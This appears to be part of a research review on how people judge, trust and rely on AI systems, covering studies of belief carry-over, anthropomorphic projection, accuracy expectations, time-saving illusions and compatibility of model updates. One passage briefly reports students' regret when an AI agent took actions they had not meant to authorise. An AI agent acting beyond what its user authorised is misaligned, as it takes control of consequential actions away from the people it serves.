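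A small additional study suggests that people generalise more accurately about other people than about language models. Participants judged answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or an AI had given them. The more confident they were that a person would get the next question right, the more often that person did. This relationship was less clear for AI models. The study covered only two kinds of question, and the human answers came from 15 people.

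### Do stronger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues next asked whether people's beliefs matched what eight language models could do. They tested each model on 500 sampled pairs of questions. If the model answered the second question correctly, it scored b, the person's belief that it would. If it answered incorrectly, it scored α(1 − b), so a model's score was higher when people doubted it on the questions it got wrong. They then divided the total by the highest score possible for that model.

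The weight α represents the stakes, measured as the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. A person should use the model only when she believes the probability that it will answer correctly is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Language model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
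| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, scored best at 50% and 90%. At 99% it scored worst, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

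The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The difference between the best and worst scores at 99% is only 0.013, and the researchers give no margin of error. They also used BERT's predictions to estimate what people would have believed about these eight models, rather than asking people directly. When they repeated the analysis with another scoring formula, GPT-4 again came last at 99%, but it was still first at 95%.

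The scores are also weaker evidence about people's beliefs than they seem, because GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold may reflect little more than its higher accuracy. Someone who learned nothing from the answers might put the chance of a correct answer at 62% for every question and every model. With her beliefs, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.572 at the 50% threshold, and a model that is right 35% of the time would score 0.464. These figures are very close to the scores of GPT-4 and Alpaca. At the 99% threshold, both models would score between 0.38 and 0.39, which is about where all the real models score.

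At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, and hardly at all on how many it gets wrong. A model that gets 20 questions in 100 wrong can have the same score as one that gets 65 wrong, although someone who used the second for everything would get more than three times as many wrong answers. Scores near 0.38 imply that, on the questions the models got wrong, people gave them on average roughly a 60% chance of being right. Someone who required 99% confidence before using a model would rarely have used these.

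The survey gives good evidence that people generalise in regular ways and that this can mislead them, but little evidence that the reversal in the calculus example happened with real models. All eight models are also old, and people's expectations may have changed as much as the models have, so Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting such judgments repeatedly.

### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

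The survey measured the effect of a single answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* measured how far beliefs carry over between unrelated tasks after people have seen several answers. Participants saw ten answers on each of three tasks, which came in random order. The AI was a script that was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose between the AI's answer and their own, then learned which answer was correct.

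For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. Someone who finished the first task believing that the AI was right 80% of the time would thus begin the second expecting about 12 points more than someone who had finished at 40%. Some of this pattern would arise because optimistic people give high estimates throughout. But people also seem to have carried over what they had seen, because the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted their next expectation when the researchers left stated beliefs out of the analysis.

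The researchers treat any carry-over as irrational, since the three tasks are unrelated. This standard is strict, because a user who has seen a language model do one task well has some reason to expect more of it on another if real models that are good at one tend to be good at both. The researchers fixed the accuracies in this experiment, but participants could not know that.

Carry-over matters more because people corrected it slowly, revising their beliefs only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, a typical participant would stop at about 70%. Beliefs also predicted behaviour, as Vafa and colleagues assume. When belief in the AI was 10 points higher, the odds of choosing it were nearly 20% higher. People who were more confident in their own ability chose the AI less often.

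*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students' trust in a general-purpose AI agent, a system that carries out actions for its user, varied by task. The students withdrew trust most clearly from a task whose result would be irreversible and visible to others. This seems to contradict carry-over, but it need not. A student may think the agent equally competent at drafting and sending an email but demand more certainty before letting it send one. In the terms of Vafa and colleagues, her belief b is the same for both tasks, but her threshold is higher for sending.

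Some students were also dissatisfied with an agent, even though its output was correct, because it had taken actions they had not meant to authorise. The study calls this delegation regret, and a measure of right and wrong answers would miss it.

### When there is no correct answer

Many decisions that people might give to an AI agent depend on taste, such as how much to donate to charity or how much risk to take with savings. A user therefore has to predict what the AI would choose and whether she would like that choice. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested such predictions in an online experiment in January 2025.

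The 300 American participants first made nine choices themselves. They divided money with a stranger, placed bets, weighed earlier against later payments and played two strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, had chosen on average when asked to decide for a busy user. They saw the instructions it had received and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of its actual average.

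| Decision | Participants' average choice | Their average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
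| Guess at two-thirds of the group's average number (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection. They measure it on a scale where 0 means that the prediction equals the human average and 1 means that it equals GPT-4o's choice, and the results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Even these low figures slightly overstate how close the predictions came to GPT-4o's choices, because the formula ignores direction. On the first bet, participants expected GPT-4o to risk more than people do, but it risked much less. Their prediction still scored 0.15, although it was further from GPT-4o's choice than the human average was.

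Participants also expected GPT-4o to resemble them personally, which He and colleagues call self-projection. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more than other participants predicted. The equivalent figure was between 3.5 and 5 in every problem except the prisoner's dilemma, where it was 1.5. Participants were probably not just repeating remembered answers, because generous people also predicted more generosity in a problem they had not faced themselves.

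GPT-4o made its choices without knowing anything about the participants, so the right prediction was the same for all of them. Some self-projection may still be reasonable. A person who knows little about an AI except that it learned from human writing can use her own choice as one piece of evidence about what people do, and so about what the AI might do.

In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. Self-projection was about as strong as before, but the average predictions were far more accurate. For example, participants gave a stranger an average of 20 tokens out of 100 and predicted that others would give 24. People's own choices are thus a better guide to other people's choices than to an AI's.

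Participants who used AI tools at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than the rest, and their self-projection was not significantly weaker. People may learn little about such choices from everyday use, since they seldom see what an AI would have decided for someone with different tastes.

### Delegating to an AI that seems more like oneself

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how these mistakes could harm users. Suppose a person has to decide how much to give to a charity without knowing how effective it is. She can give her usual amount, spend time researching the charity and then give the ideal amount, or let an AI decide. Her loss is the squared difference between the amount given and her ideal amount. If her usual amount misses the ideal by about one unit, her average loss from giving it is 1.

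Now suppose that the AI always misses by 2.1 units, but anthropomorphic projection leads her to expect a miss of only half that. If she let the AI decide, she would lose 2.1² = 4.41, but she expects to lose 1.05² = 1.10. This is still more than 1, so she makes the decision herself. Then the developer improves the AI, and its error falls to 1.9 units. She now expects to lose 0.95² = 0.90, so she lets the AI decide whenever research would cost her more than that. Her actual loss is 1.9² = 3.61. She is worse off even though the AI has become better at every decision, because the small improvement led her to use a system that was still much worse than her usual amount.

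Self-projection can also leave a user with more unusual tastes better off than one closer to the average. Suppose the AI now makes the ideal choice for an average person, and a user's tastes differ from the average by 1.6 units. If she projects 40% of that difference onto the AI, which is close to what the experiment found, she expects a loss of 0.92 and sometimes delegates. When she does, her actual loss is 2.56. A user whose tastes differ by 1.7 units expects a loss of 1.04 and never delegates.

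As in the calculus example, the harm comes from how the user responds to the AI. She could avoid it by ignoring the improvement, and a large enough improvement would make delegation the right choice. The experiment did not let anyone delegate, so it supports the assumptions about beliefs but does not measure the losses. It also gave GPT-4o no information about the user. A real user could easily remedy this by stating her preferences, but she may not think to do so if she assumes that the AI already shares them.

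He and colleagues expect self-projection to persist across AI models, because people with different tastes will keep making different predictions about the same system. The size of the anthropomorphic error, however, is specific to GPT-4o, which answered without first writing out its reasoning. Later models may make choices closer to what people expect.

### Making abilities easier to predict

Continued use may not correct a user's false beliefs because those beliefs determine which evidence she sees, as with the firm that Dreyfuss and Raux analysed. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, workers who use an AI only for tasks they consider safe change their experience of it. The business owner who uses a language model only for summaries will see many good summaries and learn nothing about how well it writes emails.

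Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell users where a model fails, which requires failures that someone can describe. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, searched for them in 4,900 school mathematics problems, which the dataset's creators had sorted by the skill required. They counted a skill as worth warning about if the model got at least a third of the problems requiring it wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user would find the single warning easier to remember, but it wouldn't cover almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors.

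Another approach is to have the model explain its answers, in the hope that this helps people predict its next one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with 28 people who predicted GPT-4's replies to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If people choose tasks for the model based on what they believe it does well, becoming much more confident but only slightly more accurate could lead them to give it more tasks that it does badly.

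Developers could also change the model itself. In the calculus example, a broader model that declined single-variable questions would get 200 out of 200 right, even if the user still believed it could do everything. Comparing models on this quality requires tests that measure more than accuracy, such as *PredictaBoard* (2025), which measures how predictable language models' scores are.

Users may be unable to predict some of an AI's errors, however much they learn about it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides AI models' errors into systematic errors (bias) and random errors (variance). Larger and more capable models made fewer errors, but random errors often made up a larger share of the total, depending on the task's difficulty.

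## Expectations before use, and trust after errors

People usually have some idea of how good an AI is before they see any of its answers. Its developer may publish an accuracy figure, or its description may make it sound friendly or fast. These expectations affect whether people try the AI and how they interpret its first mistakes.

### Stated and observed accuracy

A hospital that buys a readmission classifier will probably know how accurate it was on test cases, and its doctors then see how well it does on their own patients. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied how people combine these two kinds of evidence. In three online experiments, participants read about 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction they saw a model's prediction and could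 change their own. They weren't told which predictions were right, but after 20 dates they saw their own score and the model's.

In the first experiment, some participants read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier dates, and others got no figure. All the figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies and picked dates on which all four made the same predictions. The model was correct on 16 of the first 20 dates for everyone, so the groups differed only in the figure they had read.

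Yin and colleagues measured how often people switched to the model's prediction after first disagreeing with it. They call this trust, but in this report's terms it is reliance. Before the results screen, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched more often than the rest. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

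The other two experiments varied what participants saw on the results screen.

| Participants | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Did the stated figure still matter after the results screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | No significant effect |
| | | 100% | Yes |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at all three levels |

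The results for an observed accuracy of 55% seem to conflict, but the third experiment used a wider gap between stated accuracies, which made an effect easier to detect. In that experiment, people also relied more on a model with higher observed accuracy, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

Participants gave the 20 dates a lot of weight. The researchers had tested their models on 500 people, although participants knew only that the test set was large. If a model that scored 90% on that test gets 16 of the next 20 cases right, its combined record is 466 out of 520, or 89.6%. With the same 16, a model that scored 60% has a combined record of 60.8%. Someone who pooled all the evidence would therefore hardly have changed her estimate of either model's accuracy. Even a model with 90% accuracy has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 20.

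Pooling is correct only if the new cases resemble the test cases. If a hospital's patients differ from those in the developer's data, a doctor is right to give more weight to her own experience. Yin and colleagues make both points and recommend that designers explain the uncertainty in a score based on a few cases.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two AIs with the same accuracy can seem very different in use. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. People in a pretest had expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint. They built two versions with this accuracy, one that tended to highlight too much and one that tended to highlight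 too little.

| In 20 emails | Highlights too much | Highlights too little |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting requests found | 5 of 7 | 5 of 13 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Users' average rating of how well it worked | 71% | 58% |

The 325 people in the analysis also said they were more willing to use the version that highlighted too much. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because practitioners commonly assume that false alarms annoy users more than misses do. The researchers think the work needed to recover from each error explains the result. A user can ignore a false alarm, but after a missed request she has to read the email carefully and enter the meeting by hand. If a false alarm took 2 seconds to deal with and a missed request took 20, errors would take up 56 seconds in the version that highlighted too much and 164 seconds in the other.

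The ratings may not show that people misjudged accuracy. The scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meetings", and the two versions did detect different shares of the meeting requests (71% and 38%). The groups must also have received partly different emails, since 7 of the 20 contained a request in the first version and 13 in the second, which gave users of the second version more meetings to schedule.

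Kocielnik and colleagues also tried to prepare people for the assistant's mistakes with a gauge showing that it was 50% accurate, examples of its decisions, and a slider for choosing between more false alarms and more omissions. In a separate study of 116 people, the gauge lowered expectations, but not to 50%. Those who saw it expected the assistant to be right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest.

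Giving people more realistic expectations beforehand made them more accepting of the version that highlighted too little. After 20 emails, those who had seen one of the three designs rated their acceptance at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for those who had seen none. The designs made no significant difference to acceptance of the other version, which had come closer to what people expected. This fits a theory from marketing research that satisfaction depends on how experience compares with expectation. But the prepared users did not handle their emails significantly faster or more accurately.

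### Describing the same AI differently

A description of an AI can affect how people rate it even if the description, unlike an accuracy figure, gives no evidence about the AI. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), everyone talked to the same chatbot, but some people first read that it had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and others that it had no motives. Those who believed that it cared rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

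The effect resembles a placebo, where expecting a benefit produces some of it. Feeling understood may be much of the benefit of a companionship chatbot, but a doctor's belief in a classifier's good intentions does not make its recommendations more accurate. The comparison is also between people who held different beliefs about the chatbot, and those who already viewed AI favourably may have been more inclined to believe that it cared. The delegation experiment with "Morgan" and the "black box" is better evidence that a description can affect decisions as well as ratings.

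### Expected time savings

People also use AI to save time, and they can be wrong about how much it saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants and 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a short text. For the main comparison, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take. Another 1,001 did the tasks, randomly assigned to work either alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

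| Average time per task | Alone | With the chatbot | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The actual saving was not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, people with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than people without it. The forecasts of unaided work were good, so almost all of the error was in the forecasts of work with the AI. People may have thought of how fast a chatbot answers and forgotten the time they would spend themselves, which averaged 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds dealing with the replies. They expected much less from human help, predicting that a highly intelligent partner would save them only about 11 seconds.

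The chatbot did make the tasks feel easier. On a seven-point scale, people rated their effort at 1.74 with it and 2.36 without it, a smaller difference than they had expected. A person who dislikes mental arithmetic may still be getting what she wants from a chatbot that saves her no time. Yu and colleagues describe such use as inefficient, partly because people in another of their studies reported slightly more effort with the chatbot than without it. But those participants chose whether to use it, and may have done so when they found a task hard. The main comparison is better evidence because it used random assignment.

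The study with a free choice also compared how often people use AI with how often they say they would. One group said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of tasks, but another group used it for 47%. On the easier tasks the figures were 20% and 38%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate their own use of AI. The evidence for this is weaker than for the misjudged time, because the first group stated preferences rather than predicting their behaviour. The second group had a chatbot directly below the answer box, and a single prompt counted as use even if the person was only checking an answer or was curious.

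Using the AI did not correct these beliefs. In the third study, people who had to do two tasks with the chatbot then chose it for 44.5% of further easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone. The chatbot group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. This may partly be inertia, since people tend to continue with what they were just doing, and the study measured only the next few minutes.

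A smaller study by the same team, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. People who used AI more often were no better at forecasting how much time it would save. The chatbot saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, so people were sometimes right to expect a saving. The largest error was on a logic problem, where people expected the chatbot to save them more than two minutes, but it made them almost two minutes slower because its long answers were hard to follow.

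A user has trouble learning from such a mistake because she never finds out how long the task would have taken her without the AI. For example, AI tools slowed down software developers in METR's 2025 trial, but Qi and Wang report that the developers still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. The slowdown applies to the tools and tasks in that trial, and coding tools have changed a great deal since.

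### How much one error should matter

One older explanation for why people react strongly to a machine's errors is that they expect machines to be almost perfect. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues for the claim that most users do not expect applications to be inconsistent or make mistakes. More recent findings suggest that people expect less than this, at least of AI. People expected the meeting assistant to be right about 75% of the time, and speed-dating participants who got no accuracy figure followed the model about as often as those told it was 60% or 70% accurate.

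A person's expectations still determine how much an error should change her mind. Suppose a doctor's first impression of a classifier counts for as much as ten observed cases. If she expects it to be right 90% of the time, her first impression is equivalent to having seen nine correct recommendations and one wrong one. Another error lowers her estimate to 9 out of 11, or 82%, and she must then see nine correct recommendations to return to 90%. In general, if she expects an accuracy of m, she needs m/(1 − m) correct recommendations to return to that estimate after one error.

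| Expected accuracy | Estimate after one error | Correct recommendations needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1 |
| 75% | 68% | 3 |
| 90% | 82% | 9 |
| 99% | 90% | 99 |

An error should therefore affect her estimate more than a success does whenever she expects the AI to be right more than half the time. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated production line in which a system's failures did affect trust more than its successes, and Vafa and colleagues saw a similar difference in people's beliefs about language models. This asymmetry can be reasonable, but people make a mistake if they abandon the AI while it is still the better choice. If the doctor would be right 75% of the time by herself, one error is not enough reason to stop using a classifier she still expects to be right 82% of the time.

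The order of the errors should not affect the doctor's final estimate of the classifier's accuracy if the classifier stays the same and she keeps watching it. Suppose her first impression counts as 9 correct recommendations out of 10, and the classifier is then right about 27 of her first 30 patients. Her estimate ends at 36 out of 40, or 90%, whether the three errors come first or last. But suppose she stops consulting the classifier when her estimate drops below her own accuracy of 75%. Three errors at the start would lower it to 69%, and she would never see the 27 correct recommendations that followed. If the errors came at the end, her estimate would rise to 97% and then fall only to 90%, so she would keep consulting the classifier.

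Early errors can thus do lasting damage even if the doctor weighs the evidence correctly, because she may stop collecting more. The firm that projected human difficulty onto its AI had a similar problem. Qi and Wang also mention a theoretical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they do not experiment enough. A hospital could reduce this risk by showing the doctor the classifier's results for a while, even when she does not follow its recommendations.

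An error made with high confidence can be harder to recover from, because it also raises doubts about the AI's other confident answers. Suppose a classifier reports 99% confidence in its answer. The doctor thinks there is a 95% chance that answers with this reported confidence are right 99% of the time, and a 5% chance that they are right only 80% of the time. A wrong answer is 20 times as likely in the second case, so by Bayes' rule a single error raises the probability she gives to that case from 5% to 51%. She would then need to see about 14 correct answers at the same reported confidence before that probability fell back to about 5%.

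### Aversion and appreciation

Experiments on how people react to algorithms have produced two findings that seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term algorithm aversion. Yin and colleagues summarise their work as showing that people stop trusting an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even if it predicts better than people do. Logg, Minson and Moore found what they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants put more trust in predictions, such as those about romantic matches and song popularity, when they believed the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

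These experiments asked people to compare different things. The same person could favor an algorithm before seeing it make errors and lose trust in it afterward, showing first appreciation and then aversion. People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference when people chose between the algorithm's prediction and their own. A doctor might prefer a classifier's advice to an unknown colleague's and still prefer her own judgment to both.

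Whether people accept an algorithm's advice also depends partly on the kind of task. Yeomans and colleagues found that people preferred human recommendations to an algorithm's when predicting which jokes someone would find funny, although the algorithm did better. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people conformed more to an AI when counting dots and more to other people when interpreting emotions in abstract images. But people in Logg's experiments accepted algorithmic advice about romantic attraction, which is also subjective, so the subject alone does not determine whether people will accept an algorithm's advice.

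Another difference is whether people know how well they would do without the algorithm. In the first speed-dating experiment, average reliance rose in all ten groups after participants learned that the model had got four out of 20 dates wrong. It rose even among those who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Reliance should have fallen if errors alone caused aversion, but the same screen also showed participants their own scores, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model.

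Yin and colleagues used the first two experiments to look for the reason. The explanation that fits best is that people compared their own score with the model's and relied on the model more if it had scored higher than they had. If they had compared the model's score with its stated accuracy, reliance should have fallen where the model scored below its stated accuracy, but it did not. If they had compared their own score with the stated accuracy, people who beat that figure should not have relied on the model more. Yet the 176 people who beat the stated accuracy but not the model's actual score also tended to rely on it more afterwards.

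The exception was a model with a stated accuracy of 90% that scored only 55%. People who had done even worse did not rely on it significantly more, perhaps because the large gap between its stated and actual accuracy made them doubt it altogether. The analysis was also exploratory. Every participant saw the results screen, so reliance might have risen somewhat in the second half even without it. Participants also saw only totals, whereas people in the aversion experiments watched the algorithm make mistakes. Seeing a particular bad prediction may put people off more than seeing a score of 16 out of 20, but Yin and colleagues did not test this.

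Control can also reduce aversion. In later work by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could make small changes to its predictions. The speed-dating participants always made the final decision, which may be another reason they accepted an imperfect model.

People react in these ways only if they notice that the AI is wrong. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, shows that they often do not. Qi and Wang cite a study in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to abandon correct diagnoses. A radiologist who never discovers the error has no reason to trust the AI less.

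### Rejecting a good lie detector

People tend to overestimate their ability to detect lies. Without special methods, they do about as well as guessing. Loconte and colleagues asked 373 people to judge whether ten statements about car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true, with the help of a fictitious AI. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. It rated each statement from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants then gave their own rating on the same scale.

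The researchers measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. People using the accurate AI scored only 0.76, though they could have scored 0.90 by copying its ratings. People with the poor AI scored 0.57, which was not significantly better than the AI's own 0.54.

Participants departed further from the AI's rating when the AI was more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. Loconte and colleagues had expected participants to stay closer to the accurate AI's rating when it was more confident, and they conclude that people reject confident accusations. The accurate AI was usually right, so most of the confident judgments its users resisted must have been correct.

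The distance between two ratings is a poor measure of rejection. Suppose someone would rate a statement +20 on her own, and her final rating is halfway between that and the AI's. If the AI rates it −45, she ends at −12.5. Her rating is 32.5 points from the AI's, but she agrees that the statement is a lie. If the AI rates it −5, she ends at +7.5. Her rating is now only 12.5 points from the AI's, but she judges the statement to be true. By this measure, a person who always gives the AI the same weight will therefore seem to resist it more when it is confident.

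The averages suggest that people tended to discount the AI's accusations rather than reject them. When the accurate AI called a statement a lie, its rating averaged about −25, and participants moved 17 points towards the truthful end. Their own ratings averaged about −8, still slightly on the side of a lie. Their lower score of 0.76 shows that they lost much of the AI's accuracy, but the main analysis did not separate the AI's correct judgments from its incorrect ones, so it cannot show how often people overturned a judgment that was both confident and correct.

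The researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so high-confidence judgments were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones. Someone using the accurate AI would therefore have got the most verdicts right by accepting all of its judgments, regardless of confidence.

Participants may have had reasons to avoid accusing people of lying. Someone who thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad as believing a lie should call a person a liar only if she is more than 90% sure, and an AI that is right 89% of the time falls just short of that. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that the social consequences of accusing someone made participants cautious. However, participants were not told what would happen to the accused and were not paid for correct answers.

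Overconfidence seems to have contributed too. On a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better), even participants with the accurate AI gave an average of 5.95, slightly in their own favour. Those who thought more highly of themselves departed further from the AI's ratings, although the correlation was modest (0.34). Unlike the speed-dating participants, these participants had not learned their own scores.

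Trust may also depend on whether people ask for the advice. Loconte and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who chose to see a lie-detection algorithm's prediction were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw one every time. Having a choice may not have increased their trust, since people who already trusted the algorithm were probably more likely to ask.

Yin and colleagues suggest having people make some predictions alone before they use a model, so that they learn how accurate they are. This could help with lie detection, where people's confidence in their own judgment is poorly founded. It requires enough cases with known answers that a run of luck does not decide the result. A doctor would also learn only whether the classifier is better than she is overall, and she would still have to learn for which patients it is not.

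## AI updates that break what users have learned

When a developer updates a classifier, much of what a doctor has learned about its errors can stop being true. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a classifier that predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. Nobody tells her, so she keeps accepting its recommendations for them and makes some wrong decisions.

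### Accuracy and backward compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. For an AI, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, the share of the cases the old version h₁ got right that the new version h₂ also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both versions get right) / (cases h₁ gets right).

The same gain in accuracy can produce different values of this score. Suppose an AI improves from 800 correct answers in 1,000 to 850. The new version might still get all 800 of the original cases right, for a score of 100%. Or it might get 150 of them wrong and all 200 of the other cases right, for a score of 81%. If its errors were unrelated to the old version's, the score would be about 85%, the same as its accuracy.

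Now suppose the doctor accepts the old AI's answers on exactly the 800 cases it gets right and overrides it on the other 200, where she is right 85% of the time. The team gets 800 + 170 = 970 cases right, or 97.0%. The new AI is right on 850 cases, made up of 720 of the original 800 and 130 of the other 200. Its compatibility score is therefore 720/800, or 90%. If the doctor keeps her old habits, she accepts 80 wrong answers in cases where the AI used to be reliable, and she still overrides it on the other 200. The team then gets 720 + 170 = 890 cases right, or 89.0%, even though the AI's own accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%.

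The table shows what she could recover by relearning, if she is right 85% of the time on any case she decides herself.

| What she learns about the new AI | Cases she overrides | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (old habits) | 200 | 89.0% |
| Only where it has become reliable | 70 | 90.95% |
| Only where it has become unreliable | 280 | 95.8% |
| Both | 150 | 97.75% |

Most of the recovery comes from finding the 80 new errors. Once she has relearned completely, the team does 0.75 points better than before the update, and she has 50 fewer cases to decide alone. But if she keeps her old habits for 300 cases before she relearns, she makes 24 more mistakes than she would have made without the update. With a gain of 0.75 points, she needs another 3,200 cases to make up for them.

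While the user keeps her old habits, the team's accuracy is 0.17 + 0.8C, where C is compatibility, and does not depend on the new AI's overall accuracy. Even if the new AI got all 200 of the old failures right, making it 92% accurate, the team would stay at 89.0%. Once she has completely relearned, the team's accuracy is 0.85 + 0.15q, where q is the new AI's accuracy, and compatibility no longer matters.

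An update's new errors hurt the team only in cases where the user trusts the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if it introduces no errors in cases where she trusted the old version and it was right. A globally compatible update introduces no errors in any case the old version got right, so it is compatible with every possible mental model. Developers with many users can rarely track what each of them believes, so the compatibility score counts all the cases the old version got right.

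### An update in the middle of the game

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with Marvin, the AI in their assembly-line game. Players made 150 decisions, and after the first 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the error rule stayed the same. Others got a compatible update that narrowed the error rule, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. The rest got an update that introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right.

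Compatible updates improved the team's score. After the incompatible update, players scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their scores dropped, then stabilised again as they learned the new rule. The comparison with the old Marvin is less certain, however, because no group played all 150 rounds without an update. Bansal explains in his dissertation that the researchers extrapolated the scores for the old Marvin from earlier experiments, assuming that players had nothing left to learn by round 75.

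The game also gave players little chance to benefit from an incompatible update. A player who knows exactly when the old Marvin errs earns 3.2 cents per object on average, and one who knows the new rule earns 3.4. If all of the new errors fell on objects she had learned to accept, a player who kept her old habits would earn only 0.2 cents per object. With 75 rounds left, five rounds of old habits would be enough for her to finish the game with less than she would have earned without the update. The experiment is good evidence that an incompatible update disrupts a team, but it cannot show whether the same update would be worthwhile over thousands of decisions.

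### Compatibility on real data

Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the ranking measure used in the lie-detection study. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Type of classifier | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
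|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved the AUC, but none came close to full compatibility. In the worst case, the new classifier got 60% of the cases wrong that the old one had gotten right.

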